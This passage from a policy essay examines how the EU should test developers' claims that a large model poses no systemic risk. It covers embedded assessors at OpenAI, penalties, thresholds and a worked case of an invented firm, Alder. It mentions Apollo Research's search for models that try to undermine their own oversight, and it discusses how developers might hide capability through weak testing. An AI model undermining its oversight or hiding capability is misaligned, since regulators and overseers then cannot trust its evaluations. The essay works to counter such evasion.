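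OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own oversight. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

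OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Assessors inside a company can see the discarded runs and intermediate versions that a final report leaves out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is inadequate, partly because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still using the model internally. But the existing arrangements are poorly suited to rebuttals, because they cover leading developers and the OpenAI projects that Apollo and Transluce describe concern a model's behaviour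 more than its capabilities. No one has announced such an assessor at a borderline developer.

The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should disclose when a redaction affects its conclusions. A report used in a rebuttal should disclose this. The office is also considering cooling-off periods and rotation, though rotation alone did little in Gujarat.

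### Before and after the decision

Keeping duties in force until the regulator lifts them removes the reward for delay that American pesticide makers had. But developers of harmless models must then pay to comply while the regulator decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. A deadline would help, provided that missing it didn't automatically exempt the model. A regulator that missed the deadline could instead have to refund part of the developer's compliance costs, which would give officials a reason to hurry without exempting a model they hadn't examined.

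A release can also have an end date. Suppose the €20 million saving in the example builds up evenly over two years. A release that lapses after one year saves €10 million, so weak testing gains €4 million against an expected loss of €3.5 million. That makes it barely profitable, and the developer would have to deceive the regulator again to renew. The drawback is that honest developers have to repeat their tests too. Under the EU's relative test, renewal should usually get easier as the leading models improve, so an annual renewal could be short. A claim about an absolute danger needs a fuller renewal because elicitation methods improve.

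The Commission can already reopen a release when the facts change or the evidence proves misleading. The Code lists better grounds for reopening than the guidelines do. It requires a provider to update its report when, for example, the model gets new tools or more computing power, or when evaluation methods materially improve. Copying that list into each release decision would settle whether a new hacking tool counts as a changed fact.

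Penalties work better if they don't all depend on intent. A developer whose evidence turns out to be wrong could lose its release and pay what it saved, whatever its motives. Fines would punish deceit and carelessness. The Act allows them for intentional or negligent failures, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, so the Commission should put its main follow-up questions in such a request. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent the first of these requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

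Harsh penalties may also lead a developer that finds its own mistake a year later to keep quiet, and a cautious developer never to ask for release. A reduced penalty for prompt correction, without California's 30-day limit, would address much of this problem.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery with fewer resources than inspections do, because staff who stopped improving the prompts know why. The Code lists a ban on retaliation against staff who inform authorities as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The drafters wanted the AI Office to open a channel for anonymous reports, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool. The tool's value will depend on whether staff trust it and recognise weak elicitation as something to report.

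### Smaller steps or a higher line

If duties rise in steps, a developer gains less by understating its model's capability to get below any one line. If the regulator splits the €20 million of duties into four steps of €5 million, understating by one step gains €2 million and costs €3.5 million. But more lines put more developers near a line, and a developer that can hide a lot of capability may drop several steps at once. The Code requires providers to define risk tiers and describe the safeguards for each, but it lets them choose the tiers. Under Article 52, a provider is still released from either all of the duties or none of them.

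Removing the option to rebut the presumption would leave harmless models burdened, but a regulator can reduce the number affected by raising the compute threshold for everyone. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. A higher threshold would exempt most of these models, but it would also exempt the occasional small model with a dangerous speciality, so the Commission would have to be willing to designate such models itself.

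For duties as expensive as the EU's, the best combination is probably a higher threshold and a narrow rebuttal procedure that requires full logs and routine retesting.

### Cost, secrecy and skill

Few companies above the threshold are too poor to afford this much testing, though small developers may object that only a large company can. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. General benchmarks cost very little by comparison. Long campaigns by human experts are a real burden, but the Code lets small and medium-sized firms ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. The regulator could also keep the cheap first test that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose but send a random fifth of the developers whose models fail it through the full procedure, so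 that a developer couldn't count on avoiding that procedure by doing badly on one benchmark.

Full disclosure could reveal how to make a weapon or how to get a model to help make one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of public reports and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the public report. The details could then leak from whoever holds them. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the most hazardous material, inspectors should work on the developer's own machines and take away only their conclusions.

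The shortage of testers is harder to solve. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the AI Office invited only 20 organisations to its July workshop. If 100 models a year each needed an outside evaluation of 20 business days, each of those 20 organisations would spend 100 business days a year on evaluations. Funding may ease the shortage somewhat, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Rebuttals based on general benchmarks don't need specialist testers, so the regulator should reserve those testers for claims about particular dangers.

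Retesting also requires staff who can test better than the developer did. The Code's drafters recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than governments usually do. Until the office has that capacity, it should refuse claims it can't check, since the developer bears the burden of proof.

### A worked file

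Alder, an invented company, decides in January to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by June. It expects the model to be mediocre and wants it excluded from the systemic-risk class. Suppose the Commission scores general ability out of 100, and the weakest of the most advanced models gets 70. Suppose the Commission also requires evidence, beyond what Article 52 now demands, that Alder's model succeeds in fewer than 2% of a standard set of hacking attempts.

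In January, Alder files its compute estimate, the model's design, a forecast score of 55 and a test plan. The Commission leaves the duties in place and waits for the finished model. In July, Alder sends the rest.

| What Alder submits | What the reviewer asks next | Answers that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Final compute count | Do the chip owner's records agree? Does the count include fine-tuning? | Alder can't explain a large gap |
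| General score of 57, averaged over three runs | Can the Commission rerun the test on the same version? | Alder refuses access, or the rerun scores 70 or more |
| Log of 14 benchmark runs | Why do 11 of them not count? | Alder dropped runs because they scored too high, or has lost the records |
| 300 hacking attempts without a success | How many ended in a refusal or ran out of budget? | Too few real attempts remain, and Alder won't run more |
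| Record of prompts, tools and hours | Does this set-up work on a model known to have the skill? Does training on correct solutions raise the score? | The capable model fails too, or training lifts Alder's model over the limit |
| Outside evaluator's report | Who chose and paid the evaluator, and what did Alder remove? | Alder withholds passages that affect the conclusion |

Some discrepancies are harmless. If eight of the missing runs crashed and three tested an earlier version that scored 51 to 54, the log supports Alder's account. If a rerun scores 60 instead of 57, the new score should replace Alder's figure but should not block the release.

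The Commission should reject the rebuttal on the hacking evidence. If the attempts are independent, 300 failures put the success rate below 1.0% with 95% confidence. Alder then reveals that the model refused in 120 of them, and the remaining 180 failures raise the upper limit to 1.7%, still under 2%. But another 60 attempts stopped when they ran out of computing budget, and excluding those raises the limit to 2.5%.

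Alder can fix its file by running all 300 attempts again on a version without refusal training, with a larger budget. One success would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.6%, which needn't defeat the claim, while two would put it at 2.1%. The reviewer should also ask Alder to repeat any task the model solved. If the model solves it every time, the Commission should reject the claim despite the low average.

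The Commission can refuse the file on any of these grounds without accusing anyone. Alder then keeps its duties and can file again with better tests. If the Commission accepts the new file, its decision should name the version, tools and budget that Alder used in its tests, and should lapse after a year or as soon as Alder trains the model further. Before signing the decision, the reviewer should ask whether Alder plans to publish the weights, because published copies can't be recalled when the decision lapses. If Alder does plan to publish them, the Commission should require a result much further below the 2% limit than 1.6%.
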